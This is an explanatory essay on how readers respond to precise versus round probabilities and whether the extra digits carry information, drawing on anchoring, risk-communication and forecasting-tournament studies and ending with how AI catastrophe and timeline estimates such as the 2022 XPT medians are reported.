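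Jung, Perfecto and Nelson (2016) avoided this problem in *Anchoring in payment* by randomly assigning starting prices to customers of an online shop that let people choose what to pay for a bundle of digital goods. The payment slider started at $19.91, $19.99, $20.00, $20.01 or $20.09. Most people pay much less than $20, so a stronger anchor should raise the average payment. Among 714 customers, precise starting prices did not consistently raise payments compared with $20.00. The one notable difference was between two precise prices, with average payments of $12.31 after $19.99 and $10.52 after $20.01. This difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 4,110 purchases.

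The starting price itself had only a weak influence here, so its precision could have little effect. In another promotion, raising the starting price from $8 to $20 increased the average payment by about a dollar, and raising it to $50 had no further effect. Starting prices had a larger effect when purchases were imaginary. Real customers paid an average of $10.68 when the slider started at $14 and $11.26 when it started at $28.88, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). People who only imagined buying the same bundle said they would pay $13.01 and $15.78. Most experiments on precise prices also use imaginary purchases, so they may overstate the effect of precision on what people really pay.

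Reading a forecast usually costs nothing, however, so another of Jung and colleagues' experiments may be a closer comparison. They asked 1,328 customers how to split their payment between the shop and the creators of the goods, which did not change the amount they paid. The slider for the creators' share started at 49, 50, 51, 89, 90 or 91 percent. The starting point had a large effect, with customers giving the creators an average of 62 percent after the three low starting points and 89 percent after the three high ones. But they stayed no closer to 89 or 91 than to the round 90. Their average choices were 0.8 points below 89, 0.7 below 90 and 1.0 below 91. Two-thirds of customers left the slider where it was, which left less room for precision to matter, and a slider's starting point, unlike a forecast, is not a claim about the world.

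## How readers respond to precise probabilities

A buyer who sees a price of $4,885 isn't told how sure the seller is, so she may judge that from how precise the price is. A probability already expresses uncertainty about the event, so its second digit can only suggest that the forecaster knows the odds well.

Readers may judge a forecaster's confidence by the size of the number. Someone who says 90 percent sounds sure and someone who says 52 percent sounds unsure, even though 90 is a round number and 52 is more precise. These impressions don't depend on how much evidence supports the estimate.

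Readers may also judge a forecast by whether it is as precise as the event allows. David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten proposed this principle in 1995, and *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, calls it the "congruence principle". Someone who applies it would accept 16.7 percent as the chance of rolling a six, but not as the chance of a volcanic eruption.

### Decimals in a risk estimate

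Online calculators that estimate a person's risk of disease differ widely in how many digits they show. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes a 55-year-old woman who checks her ten-year risk of breast cancer on two websites. One gives 2.1 percent and the other gives 5.05399 percent, which has six significant figures even though the two estimates differ in the first digit.

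To test the effect of such digits, the researchers asked 3,422 American adults to imagine using a kidney cancer risk calculator. Participants answered questions about their health and then saw a lifetime risk estimate of about 2 percent, with up to three decimal places. They rated how believable the number was and how large the risk felt. At the end of the survey, they tried to recall the number.

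| Decimal places | Risk shown | Odds of recalling it to within 50%, relative to a whole number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.9% or 2.1% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.87% or 2.13% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.867% or 2.133% | 0.61 |

People believed the whole number most (p = 0.03), but the number of decimals explained only about 0.3 percent of the variation in their ratings. When they later compared two estimates with different numbers of decimals, large majorities found them equally believable. The effect on memory was larger and is probably more useful to anyone who designs a calculator.

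Half the participants answered 17 questions instead of 11. A longer questionnaire gives a calculator more information, so it is a better reason to trust the calculator than extra decimals are, but it made no significant difference to believability either.

These results conflict with the finding that students took precise answers to geography questions as a sign of confidence. The source may explain the difference, because the risk figures came from a website rather than from a person who chose how precise to be. Participants may also have doubted that anyone could calculate their risk of cancer to a thousandth of a percentage point. And 2 percent is coarse but not especially round, so the experiment is closer to comparing 37 with 37.2 than 37 with 40.

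### Round risks and preventive behaviour

Round numbers in health messages may be more effective than precise ones at changing what people do. In *When Numbers Make You Feel*, Wadhwa and Zhang report six experiments in which people read a message with either round or precise percentages. Where a message contained two percentages, the table gives only one.

| People analysed | Figure in the message | Outcome | Round | Precise | p |
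|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Vaccine cuts the chance of bird flu by 60.00% or 60.41% | Intention to have it (1–9) | 4.92 | 3.80 | 0.027 |
| 156 | Obesity causes 15.00% or 15.29% of deaths | Unhealthy items eaten in the next 24 hours | 1.90 | 2.65 | 0.004 |
| 184 | 20.00% or 20.37% of Americans had flu last year | Change in glasses of water drunk per day | +0.55 | −0.01 | 0.027 |
| 189 | 60.00% or 60.41% of people in Singapore have gum disease | Seconds spent flossing | 58.4 | 46.6 | 0.045 |
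| 286 | Bird flu vaccine, as above | Intention, among people who had recalled a time when their feelings guided them well | 5.56 | 4.68 | 0.032 |
| 130 | Bird flu vaccine, as above | Intention | 5.15 | 4.32 | 0.063 |

Wadhwa and Zhang argue that round numbers are easier to process, which intensifies the feelings a message provokes. In the last experiment, people who read the round figure said they would worry more about flu if they skipped the vaccine (4.54 against 3.71 on a nine-point scale), and this worry statistically accounted for their greater willingness to get vaccinated. In the fifth experiment, the advantage of round numbers disappeared among people who had first recalled a time when their feelings misled them.

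The evidence is weaker than the number of experiments might suggest. If each of the six had an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, three or four of the p-values in the table should be below 0.01, but only one is. The flossing result depends on leaving out one person who flossed for an unusually long time (p = 0.097 with that person included). In the obesity and water experiments, the numbers affected what people reported doing over the next day but not what they had said they intended to do. Harms and colleagues also failed to replicate these researchers' earlier finding about round prices.

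In the three vaccine experiments, the percentage is the vaccine's effectiveness, not the risk of disease. One possible explanation for the results is that people thought a vaccine with a round figure worked better. They did think so in the last experiment (p = 0.04) but not in the first. The link between worry and willingness remained after Wadhwa and Zhang controlled for this belief.

The most relevant result for the precision effect comes from a separate survey in which 80 people rated how confident the source of each message was. Their ratings did not differ between round and precise messages. A survey of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. Also, 15.00 is formally as precise as 15.29 because it has as many digits, although other participants considered the round figures less precise. Wadhwa and Zhang suggest that people may take precision as a sign of confidence only when the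 number comes from an identifiable person, whereas their messages came from television news or no stated source.

The kidney cancer study also complicates the idea that round numbers make risks more alarming, because participants felt the risk was slightly larger when the estimate had more decimals. Both findings could be right, since people can feel that a risk is large without worrying about it, but together they don't clearly show how to make a risk feel serious.

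### Whether numbers create an illusion of rigour

American intelligence agencies have long preferred words such as "likely" to percentages, partly because they fear that numbers would make guesses look scientific. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate said that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear in preregistered experiments with 407 national security professionals, most of them senior military officers, and 3,017 members of the public recruited online.

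In one experiment, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, drone strike or programme of aid to local forces. Half saw analysts' probability estimates in words and half saw them in percentages. They then used seven-point scales to rate their support for taking the action and for waiting for more information. If numbers create an illusion of rigour, people who see them should be more willing to act and less willing to wait. Alternatively, numbers might give the analysts' judgments more weight, making good plans look better and bad plans look worse.

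The researchers wrote optimistic, neutral and pessimistic versions of each scenario. The table gives the average change in support for action when percentages replaced words.

| Version | 208 professionals | 1,458 members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −0.10 | −0.39 |
| Neutral | −0.39 | −0.75 |
| Optimistic | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| All | −0.10 | −0.45 |

Numbers did not increase support in any version, and they reduced the public's support overall (p < 0.001). The difference in these professionals' averages could be due to chance, but another 199 professionals, who read only the neutral hostage scenario, reacted more strongly. Their support for the raid fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

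Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers make decision-makers more cautious, but the plans described in words and in numbers may not have been equally risky. The researchers assigned each word the midpoint of its range on a seven-step scale, rounded to a multiple of five. A 1990 review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, which the researchers used to check their other experiment, suggests that people usually read some of these words as higher or lower than the assigned numbers. In the neutral hostage scenario, these differences mostly made the plan look worse in the version with numbers.

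| Event | Word | Number shown | Usual reading of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the compound | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, soldiers can rescue them alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| The enemy kills or wounds soldiers | Even chance | 50% | 50% |
| The raid kills or wounds civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

The numbers shown give the rescue a 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent, chance of success. The usual readings of the words give it about a 59 percent chance, with less than half the danger to civilians. Participants who saw words also saw the seven-step scale, which may have narrowed the gap. Still, they may have been more enthusiastic partly because they imagined a better plan. Readers can also multiply the numbers and notice that the raid is little better than a coin toss, which they can't do with "likely" and "very likely."

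The scenario told all participants that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. That warning may have prevented an illusion of rigour that bare numbers would have created. The researchers judged whether the illusion occurred from participants' decisions and didn't ask how rigorous the analysts seemed. They asked participants how confident they were in their own decisions, and numbers made only a slight difference, which could be due to chance.

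The experiment compared numbers with words, and all the numbers were multiples of five, so it cannot show how readers would respond to 37 percent instead of 40. But it is evidence against the broader claim that a percentage by itself makes people rush into risky decisions.

### What happens when people write their own probabilities

In the other experiment by Friedman and colleagues, participants estimated probabilities themselves, answering 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, using either percentages or the seven verbal categories. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Someone who gives a statement a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

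Participants who used percentages scored worse than those who answered verbally, by 14 percent among the professionals and 11 percent among the public. They also gave more extreme answers. The professionals' percentages averaged 26 points from 50, compared with 19 points for verbal answers, and the public showed a similar difference. The worst forecasters accounted for most of the gap, and the better half of each group showed no significant difference.

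The experiment does not show that fine distinctions are harmful, because the researchers replaced every percentage with an average value for its verbal category to compare the two formats fairly, so 37 and 40 counted as the same answer. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, examined a much larger set of 888,328 tournament forecasts and found that rounding to such categories reduced accuracy. But the experiment does give readers a reason to be wary of treating an extreme percentage as a sign of knowledge, since some people give one merely because they were asked for a number.

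### Credibility before and after the outcome

A forecaster's reputation depends on what people think of her after the outcome is known. Jenkins and colleagues told 291 people about an erupting volcano. An expert said that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, that there was a "20% likelihood" that it would, or both, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, then rated him again after learning that the lava had travelled further than 3.5 kilometres.

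Before the outcome, the format made no robust difference to his credibility in this experiment or in two later ones. Afterwards, he lost credibility with every format. He lost the least if he had used only a number, more if he had put the number in brackets after "unlikely", and the most if he had used only a word.

Jenkins and colleagues found that ranges, such as 10–30 percent, preserved credibility as single figures did, so precision does not seem to explain why the forecaster stayed credible. A more likely explanation is that many people take "unlikely" to mean that something will not happen, so they will feel misled if it does. In earlier studies, people saw a chart of past outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart.

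*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) tested forecasts that turned out right as well as wrong, whereas the volcano experiments covered only forecasts that seemed to turn out wrong. Participants, 258 in one experiment and 601 in another, imagined asking a financial adviser whether a share would rise substantially. The adviser called a rise "unlikely" or "likely", or put the chance at about 20 or 70 percent (25 or 75 in the larger experiment). Participants followed the forecast, learned what the share did, and rated the adviser.

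| Forecast | What the share did | More credible format | Effect size *d* in each experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance of a rise | Rose | Number | 0.96 and 0.80 |
| Low chance of a rise | Fell | Word | 0.80 and 0.46 |
| High chance of a rise | Rose | No clear difference | – |
| High chance of a rise | Fell | No clear difference | – |

Numbers therefore have no general advantage over words. Collins and Mandel argue that people hear advice in a forecast and judge the forecaster by whether that advice turned out to be good. If an adviser says a share is "unlikely to rise", this sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets credit if the share falls and blame if it rises. "A 25 percent chance of rising" draws attention to the possible rise and makes the recommendation less clear. Participants in the larger experiment rated words as clearer about what to do, although they found numbers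 clearer about the probability.

Outcomes also affected credibility least when the adviser had given a low percentage, even though a 25 percent chance that a share will rise substantially is the same as a 75 percent chance that it won't. This gives some indirect support to the idea that people hear a high percentage as a firmer commitment. It does not show that they think better of advisers who give high percentages, because advisers had similar credibility on average whether their forecasts were high or low.

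Collins and Mandel go further and conclude that a forecast's measured accuracy hardly matters to readers once they have considered whether the implied advice was good. They measured accuracy by the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. But every numerical forecast in the larger experiment was either 25 or 75 percent, so the distance was always 0.25 or 0.75, depending on whether the forecast seemed right or wrong. The experiment therefore could not show whether readers would give more credit to a forecaster who said 37 percent than to one who said 40 when the event did not happen.

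Collins and Mandel measured credibility only after the outcome because they thought that people who have read a few lines about an imaginary expert have no real basis for judging him before then, and may answer only because they were asked. The same objection applies to many experiments in which people rate strangers after seeing a single number. It also offers another reason why Jenkins and colleagues found no difference before the lava arrived.

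### Hedges in a weather forecast

A forecaster can make a number less precise by changing the words around it. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) varied precision this way and kept the digits the same. In their text forecasts, tonight's most likely low either "is" a certain temperature or "might be around" it. They also compared sharp charts with fuzzier ones, and normal computer speech with slower speech that included hedges and pauses.

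Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 12 imaginary nights. Salting cost $1,000, and ice on an unsalted road cost $3,000, so salting made sense when the chance of freezing was above a third. Participants received a small bonus for the money they had left.

In the first experiment, with 109 people, precision did not affect people's decisions, their confidence in those decisions or their trust in the forecast. The researchers measured trust by asking how useful, clear and accurate the forecast was. People trusted spoken forecasts more than text or charts. In a second experiment, with 396 people and five degrees of precision, precision again had no effect on confidence, but it did affect trust in text forecasts. People trusted the version without hedges most and a heavily hedged version with the hedges in italics least, though trust did not fall steadily as the hedges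 increased.

This contrasts with the cartoon experiment by Beltrama and colleagues, in which "about" made a speaker seem less competent. But every text forecast about the roads also gave a range with a 50 percent chance of containing the true temperature, as well as the lowest and highest possible temperatures. Readers with that information learn little more about the uncertainty from "might be around", whereas for someone who reads only "about 40 percent", the word "about" is the only indication of uncertainty.

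### Readers of AI forecasts

None of these experiments showed readers a forecast about AI, and the results suggest conflicting predictions about how readers would respond to one. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe usually comes from a named person, and Wadhwa and Zhang would expect precision to signal confidence in that case. But there is no track record for such an event, so the congruence principle implies that 11.3 percent would look absurd. The findings about credibility after the outcome is known are also of little use while the outcome is years away.

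An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing different groups the same forecaster and argument, with an estimate of 10, 11 or 11.3 percent. Researchers would need to ask participants separately how likely the catastrophe seems, how much the forecaster seems to know, and how far new evidence should change her mind. If they asked only one of these questions, they might not be able to tell whether a reader found the risk more alarming or the forecaster more believable.

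## Whether forecasters who give precise numbers know more

People who trust a forecast of 37 percent more than one of 40 percent assume that precise forecasters know more. Researchers can test this using records of forecasters' past answers. But much of the evidence, including Yaniv and Foster's experiments, compares answers from the same person, while a reader choosing between two forecasters needs a comparison between people.

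### Precise answers from memory

In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (2011), Welsh, Navarro and Begg gave 40 people in Adelaide 40 facts to read, each containing a four-digit number that did not end in zero. Participants then answered questions about 20 of the facts and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. They rounded about half of their answers.

The researchers calculated correlations separately for each person. On average, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with precision and 0.27 with stated confidence. Precision and confidence overlapped, but precision still helped to predict accuracy after accounting for confidence, with an average correlation of 0.18 among people who varied their precision. The correlation between confidence and accuracy, after accounting for precision, was 0.12. These relationships are weak, but precision was about as informative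 as stated confidence.

Seven participants never rounded. Their answers missed by an average of 23.3 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for everyone else, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suggest that they typed arbitrary final digits when unsure. Seven people is a small sample, but anyone who had picked them as advisers because of their precise answers would have received worse estimates on average.

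The participants had also just read the correct figures, so anyone who remembered a figure could give it exactly. Forecasters can't recall the answer because the event hasn't happened yet. Precise numbers are therefore probably a better sign of knowledge in this experiment than in a forecast.

Welsh and colleagues also reanalyzed ranges that 123 oil industry professionals had been 80 percent sure of. Only 42 percent of the ranges contained the true value. Nearly all the ranges had round endpoints, so the researchers moved each endpoint outward by half of its smallest unit, turning 100–500 into 50–550. This raised the share containing the true value to 51 percent. Wider ranges were almost certain to contain more true values, so the increase does not prove that the professionals meant their endpoints loosely. If they did, though, some of their apparent overconfidence came from researchers reading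 round numbers too literally.

### Rounding by professional economists

If forecasters round to express doubt, they should round more when they feel less certain. Clements (2021) tested this in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, using responses from 1981 to 2019 by 127 participants in a quarterly survey of economists who forecast the US economy. The economists give point estimates of inflation and unemployment. They also give probabilities for various ranges of growth and inflation, which show how uncertain each economist feels.

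Economists who felt more uncertain did not reliably round their point estimates more, but there was little rounding overall. Fewer than a fifth of the estimates were multiples of half a percentage point, about as many as chance would produce among figures with one decimal place. Clements cites research by Binder in which nearly half of consumers' inflation forecasts were multiples of 5 percent, and consumers who felt more uncertain did round more.

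The economists did round when they gave the probability that the economy would shrink. For the current quarter, 85 percent of their answers were multiples of five. For the same quarter a year later, which is much harder to predict, the share was only slightly higher, at 88 percent. Most of Clements's comparisons again showed no link between rounding and uncertainty. But economists who felt more uncertain gave more multiples of five for the current quarter, and a statistical model that divided the answers into two types showed more spread among the rounded ones.

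Rounding was more clearly related to accuracy. Economists who rounded their probabilities more were less accurate overall, and individual economists also tended to do worse when they rounded than when they didn't. Clements examined 36 economists who had each made at least 40 forecasts, and measured their accuracy relative to colleagues forecasting the same quarter. When they gave a multiple of ten, 22 of them did significantly worse on forecasts for the current quarter, and 10 did on forecasts for a year ahead.

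These results depend on how he treats forecasts of zero. He counted them as unrounded because an economist who says zero usually means that a recession is extremely unlikely, and is usually right. When he counted them as rounded, the number of economists who did significantly worse on their rounded forecasts of the current quarter fell by more than half. So part of the apparent advantage of precise numbers comes from correct forecasts of zero, which few readers would consider precise.

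Clements also asked whether rounding causes the inaccuracy. In a simulation of economists who used their information well, rounding made their scores less than half a percent worse. But for 16 of the 36 real economists, the recession probability he calculated from their own growth forecasts was over 10 percent more accurate than the one they stated. Rounding alone cannot explain a gap that large. A more likely explanation is that weaker forecasters round more. If so, a round number is weak evidence that a forecaster is less accurate, and making her write 37 instead of 40 would not improve her forecasts.

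### How much rounding costs

The Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, shows why rounding costs so little. Suppose an event has a true probability of *q* and a forecaster says *p*. Her expected score, where lower is better, is:

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part of the expected score comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. For an event with a 37 percent chance, a forecast of 40 percent adds only 0.0009 to an expected score of 0.2331. Rounding increases the score proportionally more near 0 or 100 percent, where chance contributes less.

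| True probability | Forecast after rounding | Expected score without rounding | Expected score with rounding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 40% | 0.2331 | 0.2340 | 0.4% |
| 37% | 25% | 0.2331 | 0.2475 | 6% |
| 2% | 7% | 0.0196 | 0.0221 | 13% |
| 2% | 25% | 0.0196 | 0.0725 | 270% |

A small penalty is also hard to detect. If one forecaster correctly said 37 percent on every question and a colleague said 40, they would have to answer about 4,100 unrelated questions before the average difference between their scores reached twice its standard error. Few people will ever answer enough questions to show that they can make such a fine distinction.

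Some researchers prefer the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes misplaced certainty more severely than the Brier score does. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of someone who declares a draw certain in a football match that Brazil then wins. That forecast gets a Brier loss of 1, the worst possible, but an infinite logarithmic loss.

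### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts from the Good Judgment Project lost when they were rounded. The project competed in tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The data cover 1,832 volunteers and 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

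The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal bins and rounded each forecast to the middle of its bin. With three bins, for example, a forecast of 90 percent became 83.3 percent. They then compared each group's Brier score on each question before and after rounding. The numbers of bins match how intelligence analysts express uncertainty. "We judge" implies only that something is more likely than not, which amounts to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and a standard list of terms from "remote" to "almost certain" makes seven.

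The table gives the average increase in the Brier score across questions, followed by the median. Superforecasters were the top 2 percent of performers each year.

| Group | Average score before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% / 1.2% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 31.4% / 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% / 0.2% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 15.0% / 9.9% |
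| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 3.3% / 2.4% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 48.6% / 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% / 10.2% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 562.0% / 141.7% |

Rounding made every group's forecasts less accurate, and it affected the best forecasters most. The superforecasters' average percentage losses are high partly because they were often nearly certain and right, which made their error scores so small that even a slight increase was a large percentage. The medians are a better guide to the effect on a typical question.

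Much of the superforecasters' loss in accuracy came from rounding forecasts near 0 and 100 percent. With seven equal bins, a forecast of 1 percent becomes 7 percent. The official American scale also has seven steps, but its end steps are only about five points wide, and using it reduced the superforecasters' average loss from 40.4 to 6.1 percent. For forecasts from 0 to 14 percent, seven equal bins made their score 32.2 percent worse on the median question. The loss was 4.1 percent for forecasts from 29 to 42 percent and 1 percent for forecasts around 50 percent.

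Ordinary forecasters gained less from precision at the extremes. Rounding their forecasts of 0 to 14 percent improved the median score by 0.5 percent. We would expect this if some of them said 1 or 2 percent when they should have said 7.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person needed for the loss from rounding to be statistically undetectable. The average superforecaster needed 11.3, or steps of about nine points. Their regression suggests that an otherwise average forecaster needed only three or four. Even very good forecasters, then, rarely have records that could justify the second digit. Finer distinctions may still have had some value, but nobody answered nearly enough questions to show a difference between 37 and 40.

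### Whether the digits identify the better forecasters

When participants could choose any whole percentage, 49 percent of their forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25 percent were other multiples of five. If precise numbers reflect finer knowledge, rounding the forecasts should have reduced accuracy more for people who gave fewer multiples of ten.

After accounting for accuracy, training and several other characteristics, Friedman and colleagues found no reliable link between how often people avoided multiples of ten and how many bins they needed. If anything, people who avoided them more needed slightly fewer bins. Among equally accurate forecasters, then, a habit of writing 37 instead of 40 did not show whose extra digits were informative. Because the analysis held accuracy constant, people who used precise numbers may still have been more accurate overall, as Clements's economists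 seem to have been.

Other characteristics were better predictors. People needed more bins if they had better scores, had answered more questions, had worked in a team or had taken a one-hour course in probability. The number of questions may matter partly because a longer record makes a small loss easier to detect. Education, numeracy and tests of thinking style had almost no predictive value. A forecaster's past scores are therefore a better guide to how seriously to take her digits than the way she writes her numbers.

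### Adding noise instead of rounding

*Precision of Sets of Forecasts* (niplav, 2023) describes a hypothetical forecaster, Omar, who puts the chance of a North Korean missile test at 24.566 percent. In Omar's record, events he rates at 5 percent happen as often as events he rates at 15 percent, so most of his digits are noise. The problem is to work out from a forecaster's record which digits are noise.

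niplav argues that rounding is a poor way to do this. Moving a forecast from 37 to 40 improves its score whenever the event happens, so in a small set of forecasts the average score can go up and down as the rounding becomes coarser. Very coarse rounding turns every forecast into 50 percent, which helps anyone who does worse than chance. A reply to the LessWrong copy of *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* points out that random noise can also improve forecasts that bad if researchers use the Brier score.

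Equal steps in probability also treat very different forecasts as similar. Going from 51 to 55 percent hardly changes the odds, but going from 96 to 99.99999 percent changes them from 24 to 1 to about ten million to 1. For this reason, niplav works with log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and tests precision as follows:

1. Convert each forecast to log-odds.
2. Add a random number from a range of width *w* centred on zero, and convert the result back to a probability.
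3. Calculate the average logarithmic score, repeating the process many times to smooth out chance.
4. Increase *w* until the score has changed by 0.01.

A set of forecasts counts as more precise if it tolerates less noise. The limit was 1.19 for forecasts from the websites Metaculus and 1.32 for PredictionBook, compared with 1.28 for the Good Judgment Project's prediction markets and 1.50 for its surveys. With natural logarithms, noise of width 1.50 could turn a forecast of 37 percent into anything from 22 to 55 percent. niplav acknowledges that the threshold of 0.01 is arbitrary, so the exact limits mean little.

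A deeper problem is that when forecasts are well calibrated, so that events given a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time, the test doesn't measure how finely the forecaster distinguishes between probabilities. Noise lowers the expected score by roughly *p*(1 − *p*)*w*²/24, so for a given *w* the loss depends only on how close the forecasts are to 50 percent. A well-calibrated forecaster who only ever says 30 or 70 percent would reach the limit at a width of about 1.07, and the test would rate her as more precise than all four real sets.

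Rounding is still the better way to test whether the difference between 37 and 40 carries information, because it removes only that difference. niplav accepts that the lucky improvements tend to cancel out in large sets, and the tournament data are a very large set.

### Numbers to inform and words to persuade

Forecasters also choose whether to give a number. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30 percent. As Friedman and colleagues recount, the Chiefs told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought this meant the odds were good. The general who wrote the report later said he had expected readers to take it to mean "not too good".

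In that case, the vague wording seems to have been a mistake. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) tested whether people also use vague wording deliberately. In the first experiment, 500 senders saw roughly what share of the balls in a box were red. Each sender described the chance of drawing a red ball once with a number and once with either a word such as "probable" or a ten-point range such as "between 55 and 65 percent". They then said which version they would rather send to a receiver, who had to guess the true chance. Some senders were more likely to win a bonus if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high or low.

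| What the sender gained from | Preferred a word to a number | Preferred a range to a number |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | 14% | 22% |
| A high guess | 35% | 51% |
| A low guess | 40% | 54% |

Thaler and colleagues describe a second, more realistic experiment, in which 145 social scientists told 66 government policymakers how well real policies had worked. The social scientists preferred words to numbers 13 percent of the time when they gained from an accurate guess. The share was 29 percentage points higher when they gained from making the effect seem large.

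Most people seem reluctant to state a false number. In the first experiment, senders who would gain from misleading the receiver still chose, 76 percent of the time, a number that exaggerated by no more than three points. A word let them exaggerate without clearly lying, and the exaggeration misled receivers. When senders wanted to persuade, receivers' guesses were off by an average of 26.1 points after a word and 12.9 after a number. When senders wanted to inform, the average error was 8.7 points after a word and 2.5 after a number.

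A number is still only weak evidence that a speaker wants to inform, because most senders who wanted to persuade used numbers too. Suppose half of all speakers want to inform and half want to persuade, and they behave like the senders in the first experiment who chose between words and numbers. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a speaker wants to inform is then 58 percent if they use a number and 27 percent if they use a word.

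The choice also doesn't show how much a sender knew, since all the senders had seen the answer. This matters most for the ranges, because a sender who knows that 57 percent of the balls are red and says "between 55 and 65" is withholding information, while a forecaster who gives a range may be describing her doubt.

### Telling language models to avoid round numbers

If people lose information by rounding out of habit, telling forecasters not to round might make them more accurate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The models answered 100 questions about events that were settled in December 2024, after their training data ended. The researchers compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations,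 one of which told the models not to "unnecessarily favour round numbers".

That instruction did not help. The models' Brier scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, and in the main analysis the instruction made them worse by 0.011. In a simpler comparison, the difference was 0.007. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tested.

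The digits themselves probably didn't cause even this small change. If a well-calibrated model replaced each round answer with a random number up to five points away, we would expect its Brier score to rise by only about 0.0008. The instruction may have changed the models' forecasts in other ways, or the difference may be chance. Newer models may respond differently, but an instruction about digits gives any forecaster no new information about the event.

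### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

All these forecasters answered questions that resolved fairly soon. Clements's economists forecast no further ahead than the end of the following year, and forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found that precision was about as useful for the tournament's longer-range forecasts as for its shorter-range ones, but the tournament included only questions that would resolve while it was running.

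A century is about 480 times as long as 76 days, so these results cannot show how many digits are justified in a century-long forecast. A forecaster who puts the chance of a world war in the next hundred years at 37 percent may have an excellent record on questions about the next three months, but that record doesn't show whether her skill extends to a century. To find out, researchers would need many century-long forecasts with known outcomes, which nobody has.

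## How precisely AI timeline and catastrophe estimates are reported

Timeline estimates give a date, or a distribution over dates, for AI reaching a certain level of capability, and catastrophe estimates give the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Most published estimates about advanced AI concern events years or decades away, so readers can't yet compare them with outcomes to judge how many digits to trust. They can still check where the digits came from. Often the digits come from arithmetic, such as averaging two people's survey answers, dividing one count by another, or converting odds into a percentage.

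### Medians from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who debated for four months and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. Neither side materially changed the other's views, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. These were the median estimates for AI:

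| Outcome | Date | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | By 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | By 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Medians such as 2.13 and 0.38 percent look more precise than the forecasts behind them, which were extremely spread out. The highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that, across four categories of extinction forecasts from the tournament, the 95th percentile was 66,500 to 489,000 times the 5th. Switching between common methods of combining the forecasts could change the result by a factor of 12 to 179.

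The median also depends on who is in the group. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI was 0.225 percent, not 0.38. The third digit probably comes from averaging. The median of 78 numbers is halfway between the 39th and the 40th, so if those were 0.2 and 0.25, the median would be 0.225 even though neither forecaster gave three digits.

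Some of the groups were tiny. One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Only five AI experts answered, and their medians were 9.0 percent by 2030, 46.0 percent by 2050 and 87.0 percent by 2100. The median of five numbers is the third highest, so each figure is one person's answer with a zero added after the decimal point.

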